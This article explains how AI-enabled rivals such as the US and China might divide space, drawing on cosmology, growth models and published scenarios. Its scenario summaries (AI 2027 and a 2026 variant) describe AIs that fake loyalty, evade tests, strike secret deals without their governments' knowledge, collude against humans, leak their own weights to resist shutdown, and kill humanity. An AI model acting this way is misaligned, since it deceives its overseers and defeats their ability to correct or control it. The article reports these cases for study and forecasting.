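# How Rival AI-Enabled States Might Divide the Resources of Space

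## What it would mean for rival states to divide space

A division of space between rival states is a hypothetical agreement between two or more powers with very advanced AI about who may own and use what lies beyond Earth. The usual example is the United States and China, which lead in AI. Suppose that both acquire superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) and that neither can defeat the other. The resources available would include the Sun's light, nearly all of which now escapes into empty space, the unowned metals in asteroids, the other stars of the Milky Way, and billions of other galaxies. The two governments could race for these resources, fight over them, or agree on shares.

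No government has proposed dividing the cosmos. The idea comes from philosophers, researchers who study the long-run effects of AI, and scenario writers, whose *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are forecasts in the form of fiction. Actual diplomacy has nearer goals. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a profile from a careers-advice charity, describes the American-led Artemis Accords on space exploration, which more than 40 countries have signed, and a joint Chinese-Russian lunar programme with its own rival rules. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, attributes the lack of anything larger to the fact that the people who would have to negotiate it presumably think very rapid expansion into space is vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

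### Blocs, leads and singletons

A multipolar takeoff is a rapid transition to superintelligence in which no single actor gains control over all the others. The parties dividing space would be blocs, each consisting of a state, its allies and the AI systems that act for that state. Each bloc would enter negotiations with some hard power, which is the capacity to coerce by military, cyber or industrial force.

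A negotiated division of space assumes that no bloc has a decisive strategic advantage, or that a bloc has one but chooses not to use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 as a lead in technology and other assets big enough for "complete world domination", a definition quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A bloc that far ahead would not need to bargain, and its rivals would receive only what it chose to give them.

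Such a lead could produce a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can block any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Under this definition, a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent colonies existed within its reach. Many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

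The concept of a singleton is broader than world government. A singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, and it could be a machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise doesn't interfere. If two blocs split the stars and jointly built a treaty-enforcing AI with enough hard power to hold both of them to the deal, that AI would have both of the powers in Bostrom's definition. The world would then be a singleton even though each bloc still ran its own affairs. If the blocs relied on mutual deterrence instead, the world would stay multipolar.

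Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would end up in a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to states to international bodies, and partly because surveillance and lie detection might make central control easier. One advantage he lists is that a singleton could prevent a colonisation race that uses up the resources of space. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts that outcome if there is no singleton. The main disadvantage is that a bad singleton would ruin the whole civilisation, and might last forever. Dividing space is in part an attempt to avoid the race without putting everything under one authority.

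### Why AI might bring the question forward

By speeding up economic growth, AI could move the question of who owns other stars from the far future into a human lifetime. National economies have recently doubled in size about every 30 years. Forethought estimates that once AI can do all cognitive work, physical capital (factories, robots, power plants) might double in about a year, and that near the limits of technology the doubling time might fall to weeks. Multiplying an economy by a billion takes 30 doublings, which would take 900 years at the old pace and 30 years at one doubling a year. These figures only illustrate the effect of faster growth, since no economy could sustain such a pace on Earth's resources alone.

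Self-replicating industry would let settlement expand rapidly. The 80,000 Hours profile describes small, very fast probes that use local materials and energy to build settlements from blueprints and then make more probes. Whoever launched them would not need to ship an industrial base to each star. Because many probes could leave at once, a short burst of launches might settle most of the places that will ever be settled, and nobody could easily call the probes back.

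Human governments reinterpret treaties, and the people who signed them die, but Forethought argues that states could use advanced AI to carry out commitments that bind indefinitely. A hurried agreement to divide space might then govern how galaxies are used for billions of years. The essay recommends that early rules on space expire unless the parties renew them, because nobody yet knows how to use these resources well.

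All of this rests on growth models and engineering conjecture, and no historical case supports it. Forethought calls its growth essay speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth by much. If those economists are right, the question of how rival states would divide space becomes remote again.

### How much there is to divide

The physical quantities are on firmer ground. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives the power available at each scale as follows.

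| Source | Power in watts | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that strikes the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | about 2 billion |
| The Milky Way's starlight | 4 × 10³⁷ | about 100 billion |
| Starlight of the reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | about 1 billion |

The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A bloc that held 1% of that output would have 20 million times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Collecting it would take something like a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The Milky Way shines about as brightly as 100 billion Suns. Astronomers usually estimate that it has between 100 and 400 billion stars, many of them much dimmer than the Sun.

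The reachable universe, or lightcone, is the part of the cosmos that spacecraft leaving now could ever reach without exceeding the speed of light. Ord, a philosopher who was then at Oxford, calls it the affectable universe. It has an edge because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Gravity holds our own small group of galaxies together, but the gaps between such groups keep widening, and a ray of light crosses fewer and fewer of them as time goes on. If one measures distance against the galaxies themselves, so that the expansion drops out, then light that set off at the Big Bang can never get further than 62.9 billion light years, however long it travels. It has covered 46.4 billion of those so far. Light that leaves today has the remainder:

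62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years

A sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Its galaxies make up less than 5% of those that astronomers can in principle observe today.

The sphere of reachable galaxies shrinks by about one light year in radius each year, losing roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume, or three galaxies. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, waiting 100 million years about 2%, and waiting a billion years about a fifth. In some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own group would remain within reach.

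Real ships would be slower than light, which would sharply reduce the matter a civilisation could reach, because volume grows with the cube of distance. At a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light, it could reach only a thousandth as much matter as it could at light speed. Travellers who go more than about 8.2 billion light years out can never return or get a message home, and only around 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance. A government on Earth could send settlers to the other 18 billion reachable galaxies, but it would never learn whether they had kept to any agreement.

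Ord bases these figures on the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy, the unknown component of space that drives the acceleration, never changes. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) announced findings that suggest dark energy is weakening. They come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey that is making the largest three-dimensional map of the universe. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that the survey team puts the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling that he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. By Ord's analysis, little changes as long as the expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped for good, there might be no finite limit on the number of galaxies the blocs could reach and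 divide. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion reverses and everything collapses, which would limit how long the blocs could use what they had claimed.

### Delay against ruin

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that the loss from delay should not settle whether to hurry, even though its estimate of that loss sounds worse than three galaxies a year. The paper assumes that advanced computers around each of the 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes our galaxy, could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating one human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at a time, and each century of delay forgoes about 10³⁸ lives. If each star instead supported 10 billion biological humans and no simulated minds, the loss would still exceed ten trillion potential lives every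 second.

But galaxies last for billions of years, and human choices can realistically shift the start of settlement by only years or decades. The larger danger is an existential catastrophe, which would forfeit the whole future at once by wiping out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reducing its potential. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord reaches a similar conclusion by counting lost galaxies instead of lost time, since we would have to wait about 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable volume.

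Suppose two blocs cannot agree whether to split the galaxies 50–50 or 60–40, and going to war over it carries a 1% chance of ending civilisation. If they negotiated for a million years, they would lose 0.02% of the galaxies. War would lose them 1% in expectation, which is fifty times as much, even without counting the people killed.

The argument holds only under certain conditions, some of which Bostrom spells out. The value of lives must add up across people and must not fade quickly with time. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive, as rulers may well do, has a reason to want speed, since those people must survive long enough to enjoy the results. Such a person must weigh the risk of those people dying of old age against the risk of catastrophe.

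Bostrom's calculation also covers humanity as a whole, while each bloc weighs its own gains and losses. A delay that barely reduces humanity's total could leave one bloc with almost nothing if its rival spends the time launching probes. The pressure to hurry comes almost entirely from the rival rather than from the expansion of the universe. Forethought argues that self-interest can still favor restraint, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The two are equal on average, though, so this persuades only a bloc that values the last fifth of the pie less than the average of the other four.

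### Territory, resources and force

"Dividing space" can mean several things, and a settlement on one of them leaves the others open.

Territory is the right to keep others out of a place, whether a crater, a star system or a region of the sky with every galaxy in it. The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, bars states from claiming sovereignty over celestial bodies.

Energy and materials can be divided among owners without drawing borders. Two blocs could run collectors side by side around the Sun and split the output by percentage, or divide asteroid metal by weight. National law already separates ownership of resources from sovereignty over territory. An American act of 2015 gives citizens and companies property rights in the space resources they obtain, while disclaiming sovereignty over the places where they obtain them. 80,000 Hours lists later laws on space resources in Luxembourg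 and the United Arab Emirates.

The right to use force covers who may keep weapons, where they may keep them, and who may act against a bloc that breaks the agreement. Each bloc could stay armed within its own region, or both could disarm and leave enforcement to a machine they had built together. This choice affects the value of the rest of the settlement, because a bloc with half the galaxies and no means of defending them would keep them only as long as its rival allowed. Dividing energy also affects military power, since energy runs the factories that make weapons and the computers that run the AI. If two blocs split the Sun's output 70–30, that split would partly determine which of them could win a later war.

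## Published scenarios of a US and Chinese division

A few writers have imagined the rivalry between the United States and China continuing until someone divides space. In most of their scenarios, AI systems negotiate the division, and at least one government never learns what its own AI agreed to. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, contributed to all the main scenarios, so they share many assumptions and some characters.

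The two endings of *AI 2027* branch from the same situation in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has built an AI called Agent-4 that is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is close behind. A committee that includes the American President must decide whether OpenBrain should slow down.

### The secret bargain of July 2028

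In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 for caution. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with models whose reasoning people can read. The first of these makes AI research 20 times faster than it would be without AI, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so DeepCent gains ground. To protect the lead, the President closes the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. According to a footnote, the United States has about 70% in total, but the American computing power outside OpenBrain is in small clusters or runs things that nobody can easily interrupt.

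By February 2028 the American AI, now called Safer-3, speeds up research 200-fold and its Chinese rival 150-fold. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, also slow Chinese progress by 40%. The President asks Safer-3 for advice and gets three strategies:

- Hold the American AIs back, in which case China deploys its own and ends up with an overwhelming advantage.
- Race until America can defeat China outright, at the risk that China sees this coming and starts a war, perhaps a nuclear one.
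- Make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and leaves more time to handle the technology safely.

The President chooses to race. He thinks that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two countries can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. His attempt to gain a decisive strategic advantage fails because the Chinese AI gives Beijing similar advice, and both countries start building robots and weapons as fast as they can.

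Both sides soon have superintelligence. The American system, Safer-4, is loyal to the people who run it, while the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, only pretends to be. In June, American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts about DeepCent-2 and offer a set of tests. The Chinese have their older models run the tests, the results clear DeepCent-2, and the talks make no progress.

In July, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge. It admits that it does not care about China at all. It wants to accumulate power and computers, work on interesting research tasks forever, and colonise the stars for resources. Safer-4 answers that it intends to help its American masters fill the universe with "utopian colony worlds populated by Americans and their allies". They settle on a division of space in which Safer-4 owns most of the resources and DeepCent-2 owns what is left,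 because Safer-4 and the United States are together stronger than DeepCent-2 and China.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't specify what share "most" means. They add only, in a footnote, that the AIs settle the exact allocation through a process closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to ordinary negotiation. Estimates based on the scenario's other figures vary widely. If the shares followed the research speeds of February 2028, America's AI would get 57% and China's 43%. If they followed computing power, and China still had the 12% of the world's supply it has in the scenario in mid-2026, the split would be closer to 80–20.

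The second term concerns Earth. DeepCent-2 has little interest in the planet or its people and will let Safer-4 do more or less what it wants there. For an extra few per cent of the resources in space, it will even let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet state. By Ord's count of about 20 billion reachable galaxies, each extra per cent would be 200 million galaxies. That is a lot to trade for a change of government in one country, and it makes sense only because Safer-4 cares about people on Earth and DeepCent-2 doesn't.

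The "Chinese" share of space therefore goes to DeepCent-2, not to China. The Chinese state supplies much of the hard power that makes DeepCent-2 worth bargaining with, but DeepCent-2 uses that power for its own benefit. Anything Chinese people later receive must come from the American-led portion, on whatever terms its holders choose.

The White House knows all this because Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately. Beijing hears only about a peace treaty, which the AIs have designed as a decoy and which looks very good for both countries. A jointly built AI called Consensus-1 enforces the public treaty and, secretly, the private one. The scenario considers whether the Americans could have told China that its AI had betrayed it. This would have been difficult even with very good lie detectors, because China would not trust detectors built by American AIs, and its own AIs might sabotage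 Chinese ones.

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. Other countries go through something similar and join a federal world government that has the United Nations name but is plainly under American control. People begin to settle the solar system. The scenario leaves open how they share the American-led portion, and a footnote lists property rights in space among the questions that still need a collective decision. A very small group of people controls the AIs, so those people would presumably have a large say in that decision.

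### The merger in the race ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain doesn't slow down, and Agent-4 secretly builds its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 doesn't rush to leave Earth, because a few years' delay would lose it only a tiny fraction of the lightcone, whereas a rash move might let humans stop it permanently. This is Bostrom's argument about delay and ruin, applied to an AI that sees humans as the danger.

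DeepCent-2 works out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two have somewhat different goals, but in 2028 they agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons. By 2029 the arms race is frightening enough that both governments welcome the AIs' proposal to end it. Both countries will replace their AIs with a single successor, again called Consensus-1, which is supposedly meant to help America, China and everyone else flourish.

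Consensus-1's real purpose is to serve the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and by 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun. The two AIs combine their goals in one agent with no rival, a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and nobody receives a percentage of space's resources in this version. The Chinese AI's goals get some weight, but Kokotajlo and colleagues skip the details because "it didn't seem important".

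The outcome for humans depends almost entirely on whether the American AI is loyal. If it is, Americans and their allies get most of space, and if it isn't, everyone dies. The two endings differ much less for the Chinese government, which loses everything in both because it trusts DeepCent-2.

### A three-way split

A 2026 variant of the story, written with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland, does give percentages. It changes two main assumptions: three American companies are within a month of one another at the start of 2027, and Agent-4 resists when its makers become suspicious.

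Agent-4 first lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and so gains an ally in the leading Chinese AI, later called Deep-2. When the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, it leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) across the internet. It then offers its services to several dozen governments as protection against American domination, and more than a dozen, including Russia, India, Brazil and Iran, start using it. The United States moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to a rival company, Elaris Labs, whose AI, Elara-3, is loyal.

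In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have been hoping for a world war that would cripple humanity's defences. America's restrained reply convinces them that they probably won't get one, so they offer to let Elara-3 do as it likes with Earth if it splits the rest of the universe with them. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will hold the other 25% for the United States and its allies.

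Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and because the Chinese leadership, which trusts it, is much stronger than any of the governments that use Agent-4. This part of the split follows strength, as in *AI 2027*, but America and Elara-3 accept only a quarter even though they would probably win an all-out conflict. Elara-3 hates the death and destruction of war and, like the people it represents, prefers a small, certain share to the risk of losing everything. Its opponents are more willing to gamble because they expect America to outcompete them if nothing changes, and they want galaxies badly enough to risk annihilation.

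The reasoning is plausible, but the size of the concession looks arbitrary. About a month earlier, Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their own chance of taking over at only 10%. On that estimate, a war would be worth about a tenth of the universe to them, yet they get three quarters of it. To accept such terms, Elara-3 would need an extreme aversion to war or a much lower estimate of its chance of winning. It might have both, since the other side holds biological weapons and a war would kill a great many people, but the story doesn't show whether these reasons justify so large a concession.

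Afterwards the plot rejoins the slowdown ending. Consensus-1 enforces the secret split, the Chinese Communist Party falls, countries join an American-led world government, and humanity settles a quarter of what it could have had. This resemblance is weak evidence that such a bargain is likely, because the variant's author took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems. The author also thought the deal could plausibly collapse into world war, and chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to model.

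### Personal claims instead of national shares

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the US and Chinese governments bargain openly and for themselves. They act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without a deal, it would arrive in 2030.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the earlier scenario and some of this one, describes the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. They raise the permitted level of AI capability together, pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. China agrees partly because it shares American fears about the pace of change and the risk of extinction, and partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with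 an enforced tie.

The plan is meant to keep either country from outgrowing the other in the meantime. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would have risen about ninefold (1.25 to the tenth power), and America "could easily crush its rival". The countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them monitor.

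*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a long review of responses to the plan, relays the objection that China might accept equality in AI but would never sign a treaty that makes American superiority permanent, while America would insist on staying ahead. If that is right, there may be no deal that both countries would accept. The reviewer thinks a deal would be hard to find but would bring very large gains, and is personally "100% fine with trading away half the lightcone", while granting that others may not be.

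More powerful nations would still have more say under the agreement over which AIs anyone may build. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the rule that a way of training AI is banned if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe.

Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are trustworthy, governments hand over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of the state, which includes the nuclear weapons. Humans continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon after, and space is divided only after that. The details are in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. The main text omits them out of concern that discussing which kind of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

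The main terms appear in *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026), an essay by a critic who likes most of the plan but rejects this part. In the plan's epilogue, people receive claims to cosmic resources, which they may sell for assets on Earth. Rich people can then buy other people's galaxies, so permanent property rights over space come to reflect the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI. The epilogue also reserves 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically.

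The supplement also suggests ways to slow the process. One is a waiting period before anyone may sell, which it calls somewhat paternalistic. Another is releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Staged release would leave later generations something to allocate and a chance to correct the first round if it went badly.

Readers commenting on the announcement *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) call the claims tickets. One of them puts the expected value of a ticket at a ten-billionth of the lightcone, which comes to two galaxies per person with 20 billion galaxies in reach. The scenario limits what owners could do with their galaxies by banning slavery and torture. According to the supplement, deciding exactly what those bans cover may take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). In the same discussion, a co-author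 of the scenario tells a reader that the epilogue is a sketch of what good solutions might look like, and that in practice people should mostly leave such problems to the AIs.

None of these terms reserves a share of space for the United States or China. States keep some influence over the rules because the superintelligences consult human governments when planning humanity's future among the stars. Each country may also give its AIs its own values, or leave that choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs then bargain among themselves over any conflicts. Bargaining between blocs therefore continues, over values as well as territory, in a form that Alexander calls "incomprehensible".

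National totals would depend on who started with the claims and who bought them. If everyone alive received one equal ticket, China's citizens would together begin with about four times as many as America's. Sales would then shift claims towards whoever had the most wealth on Earth. What either government gained would depend on its power to tax or direct what its citizens owned, and a state that could confiscate their tickets would in effect have a national share.

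The supplement also argues against the rule that the AIs follow in *AI 2027*. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves itself) competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce the risks. *Contra AI 2040* replies that letting people buy galaxies with old wealth creates much the same incentive.

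### Forecasts and a recommendation

*AI 2027* includes an appendix to remind readers that it is a forecast, not a recommendation, and Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that the team hopes none of it comes to pass. The two endings differ somewhat in status because the team aimed for a particular outcome in only one of them. It reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It then wrote the slowdown ending, the only one in which humans receive any of space, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and found it harder to write for that reason.

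Kokotajlo and colleagues place the bargain in 2028, and they regard their forecast up to 2026 as much better grounded than what follows. They support the scenario with supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, security and AI goals, but they cover the division itself in only a few sentences and a footnote.

The AI Futures Project calls its later scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but it still contains a good deal of forecasting. The American government makes wise choices by stipulation, while every other country behaves as the project thinks it really would, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves its interests. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports an objection from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped to critique drafts, that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. China's consent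 to the treaty is meant to be realistic, but the allotment of galaxies is a proposal, so it offers little evidence about what rival states would do.

| Scenario | Parties | Basis of the shares | Outcome | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safer-4 for America, DeepCent-2 for itself | Relative power, plus a payment for abandoning China | Most of space to the American side, the rest to DeepCent-2, nothing to the Chinese state | Forecast, steered towards a hopeful end |
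| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, each for itself | No shares; the AIs merge their goals | One AI takes everything and humanity dies | Forecast |
| Variant of 2026 | Elara-3 for America and its allies, Deep-2 and Agent-4 for themselves | Relative power and readiness to risk war | 25% to the American side, 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4 | Forecast under changed assumptions |
| *AI 2040* | The American and Chinese governments, then individuals | Personal claims that owners can sell | Private holdings that come to reflect earlier wealth, with no reserved national shares | Recommendation |

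## Whether one state would pull far ahead of the other

Two blocs can divide space only if both are still powerful enough to claim a share when the division happens. One could lose that power without losing a war if the other's economy became a hundred times larger. Tom Davidson's essay on growth for Forethought examines how this might happen. It does not consider military intervention, although a state that saw itself falling hopelessly behind would have good reason to intervene.

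### How a modest lead could become overwhelming

Under ordinary exponential growth, a big economy and a small one take the same time to double, so the ratio between them stays the same. If America's output is eight times Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

AI could break this pattern by making labour something that an economy can manufacture. At present a country can invest its output in more machines but can't build more workers. Once AI and robots can do every job, more output buys more labour, which produces more output, and the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates this superexponential growth with the equation

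Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a bloc's initial output, t is the time since the start, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate is always k times output, so an economy twice as big has twice the growth rate. The denominator starts at 1 and falls steadily. When it reaches zero, at t = 1/(kY₀), the formula gives infinite output. A bloc that starts with more output reaches this point sooner.

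If two blocs started with outputs of 60 and 40, had the same k, and exchanged neither goods nor technology, the smaller bloc would take 50% longer than the larger one to reach its blow-up. Long before then, its share of their combined output would be negligible.

| Time passed, as a share of the larger bloc's time to blow-up | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
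| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc's output nearly triples, which is strong growth by ordinary standards. It falls far behind because the larger bloc's output grows a hundredfold, mostly at the very end.

The time to blow-up depends on k multiplied by Y₀, so the bloc that starts at 40 could still win. It would do so if its k were more than one and a half times its rival's, perhaps because it had better AI, or if it began this kind of growth early enough. It would need a head start of half the time that the larger bloc takes to blow up, so five years if the larger bloc takes ten.

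No real economy could reach the blow-up, since infinite output would need infinite energy and materials. Factories and robots also take time to build copies of themselves, and Davidson expects growth to stop once technology reaches its ultimate limits. How far the leader pulls ahead depends on how much growth is possible before then. In the example, if growth ended when the larger bloc had grown tenfold, it would have six times its rival's output. To reach a 99% share, it would have to grow nearly 200-fold. Once the leader reached the limits, the others would catch up, even from far behind, unless it had used its lead to seize resources in space.

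### Trade, supply chains and copying

The example leaves out trade. When countries trade extensively with each other, their growth is more like that of a single economy, so the contest is between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull far ahead of the rest.

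Davidson thinks the United States could reach that threshold by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give America about 70%. America already produces about a quarter of world output, so the comparison works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. China might pass the threshold instead if superintelligence requires a massive industrial build-up. America and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, and some analysts want them to act as a group. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

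Supply chains make it costly for any bloc to stop trading with the others. Advanced chips depend on steps carried out in many countries, and America would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could do without the firm. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level and still leave the leader with the same share of world output. If the economy were doubling every year, or every week, the leader would soon recover. It could also threaten to end trade to win favourable terms, or gradually reduce its reliance on other countries.

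This reply works only if the break shrinks both blocs by about the same proportion. Suppose it cut the smaller bloc by two-thirds, from 40 to about 13, and the larger bloc, which depended more on imports, by four-fifths, from 60 to 12. The larger bloc would then lose its lead.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can imitate technology that the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the 20th century. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to an AI, rivals can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

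Commercial interest would speed this up. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn enormous sums by, for example, telling German workers how to convert their factories to make advanced robots. Those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make Americans richer and risk losing the business to Chinese AI companies. Davidson thinks it might block sales to authoritarian rivals, as it already does with chips, or if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate the world.

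States might also refuse to join a bloc that could outgrow the rest, for fear that part of the bloc would later do the same to them. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, for example, 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson doesn't think this fear would stop a single country, whose government can prevent its regions from breaking away, or an alliance with a strong common ideology. Members of an alliance might also use AI to make a binding promise never to split, or might just take the risk.

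He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

### Whether a lead of months would be enough

In the comments on the essay, a co-author of *AI 2027* argued that this effort might be unnecessary. Rivals copy technology through spies, leaks and reverse engineering, which all work at human speed. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, its products would be long obsolete by the time rivals had copied them. Human spies would also find it harder to steal anything once AIs were doing all the secret work. On this view, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of ordinary progress, and even a small country might outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

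Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. He was assuming that the copying countries would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, while his critic assumed they would have nothing close to it for months. Davidson accepted that if AI improved as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a country six months behind might well copy too slowly to keep up.

Davidson and his critic still disagreed about how fast the leader's industry could grow. An AI that improves its own software will eventually run out of easy improvements, and the laggard can then reach a similar level. The leader needs to have built an unbeatable industrial base before that happens. Suppose it starts with a quarter of the world's physical capital and the rest of the world adds none. If the leader's capital doubles in a year, as Davidson expects at first, it will have only 32% of the total after six months. To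 pass half in six months, it would have to double its capital about every four months. His critic thinks superintelligence could achieve this, perhaps with nanotechnology, and gives that kind of outcome more than a 5% chance. Davidson accepts that estimate but doubts that industry would usually grow so fast.

He also expects existing companies to bargain hard. ASML, for example, could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months to deal with the laggard. The critic replies that a superintelligence could buy the company, hack it or hire away its suppliers. Nobody has evidence to settle this. The answer depends on how fast machines can build machines, and a lead in software is weak evidence of that speed.

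### RAND's model of lasting leads

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) models when an early lead lasts and when it fades. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and hardware such as chips and data centres. These gaps determine the gap in income. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that it works reliably, and that nobody loses control of it.

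In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and the head start is over. If T is the gap in technology and D is the gap in deployment (how widely each side uses its AI), then

- yearly change in T = aT + βD
- yearly change in D = ρT + bD

Both gaps are logarithms, so zero means parity and 2 means that the leader has about seven times as much. The number a describes how a lead in technology changes by itself. If a is negative, the lead shrinks as knowledge spreads, and a value of −0.14 halves it in about five years. If a is positive, the lead grows because better AI helps to build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The number b describes how a lead in deployment changes by itself, and Sytsma always makes it negative. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

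The blocs return to parity only if a + b is below zero and ab is greater than βρ. If a and b are both −0.2, ab is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. When both are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though each gap would close by itself. One bloc could therefore come to dominate without an intelligence explosion.

Scarce hardware can narrow or widen the gap between rivals. It limits how much AI the leader can use, which gives the follower time to catch up. But a richer bloc can spend more on chips and data centres, so the shortage can hurt the poorer bloc most.

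Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and following each run for 20 years. In about half of the runs, the leader's income ended up at least 100 times the follower's. About a fifth tended back towards parity. In the rest, the leader stayed ahead but was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with at least a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, but barely changed the share that tended towards parity.

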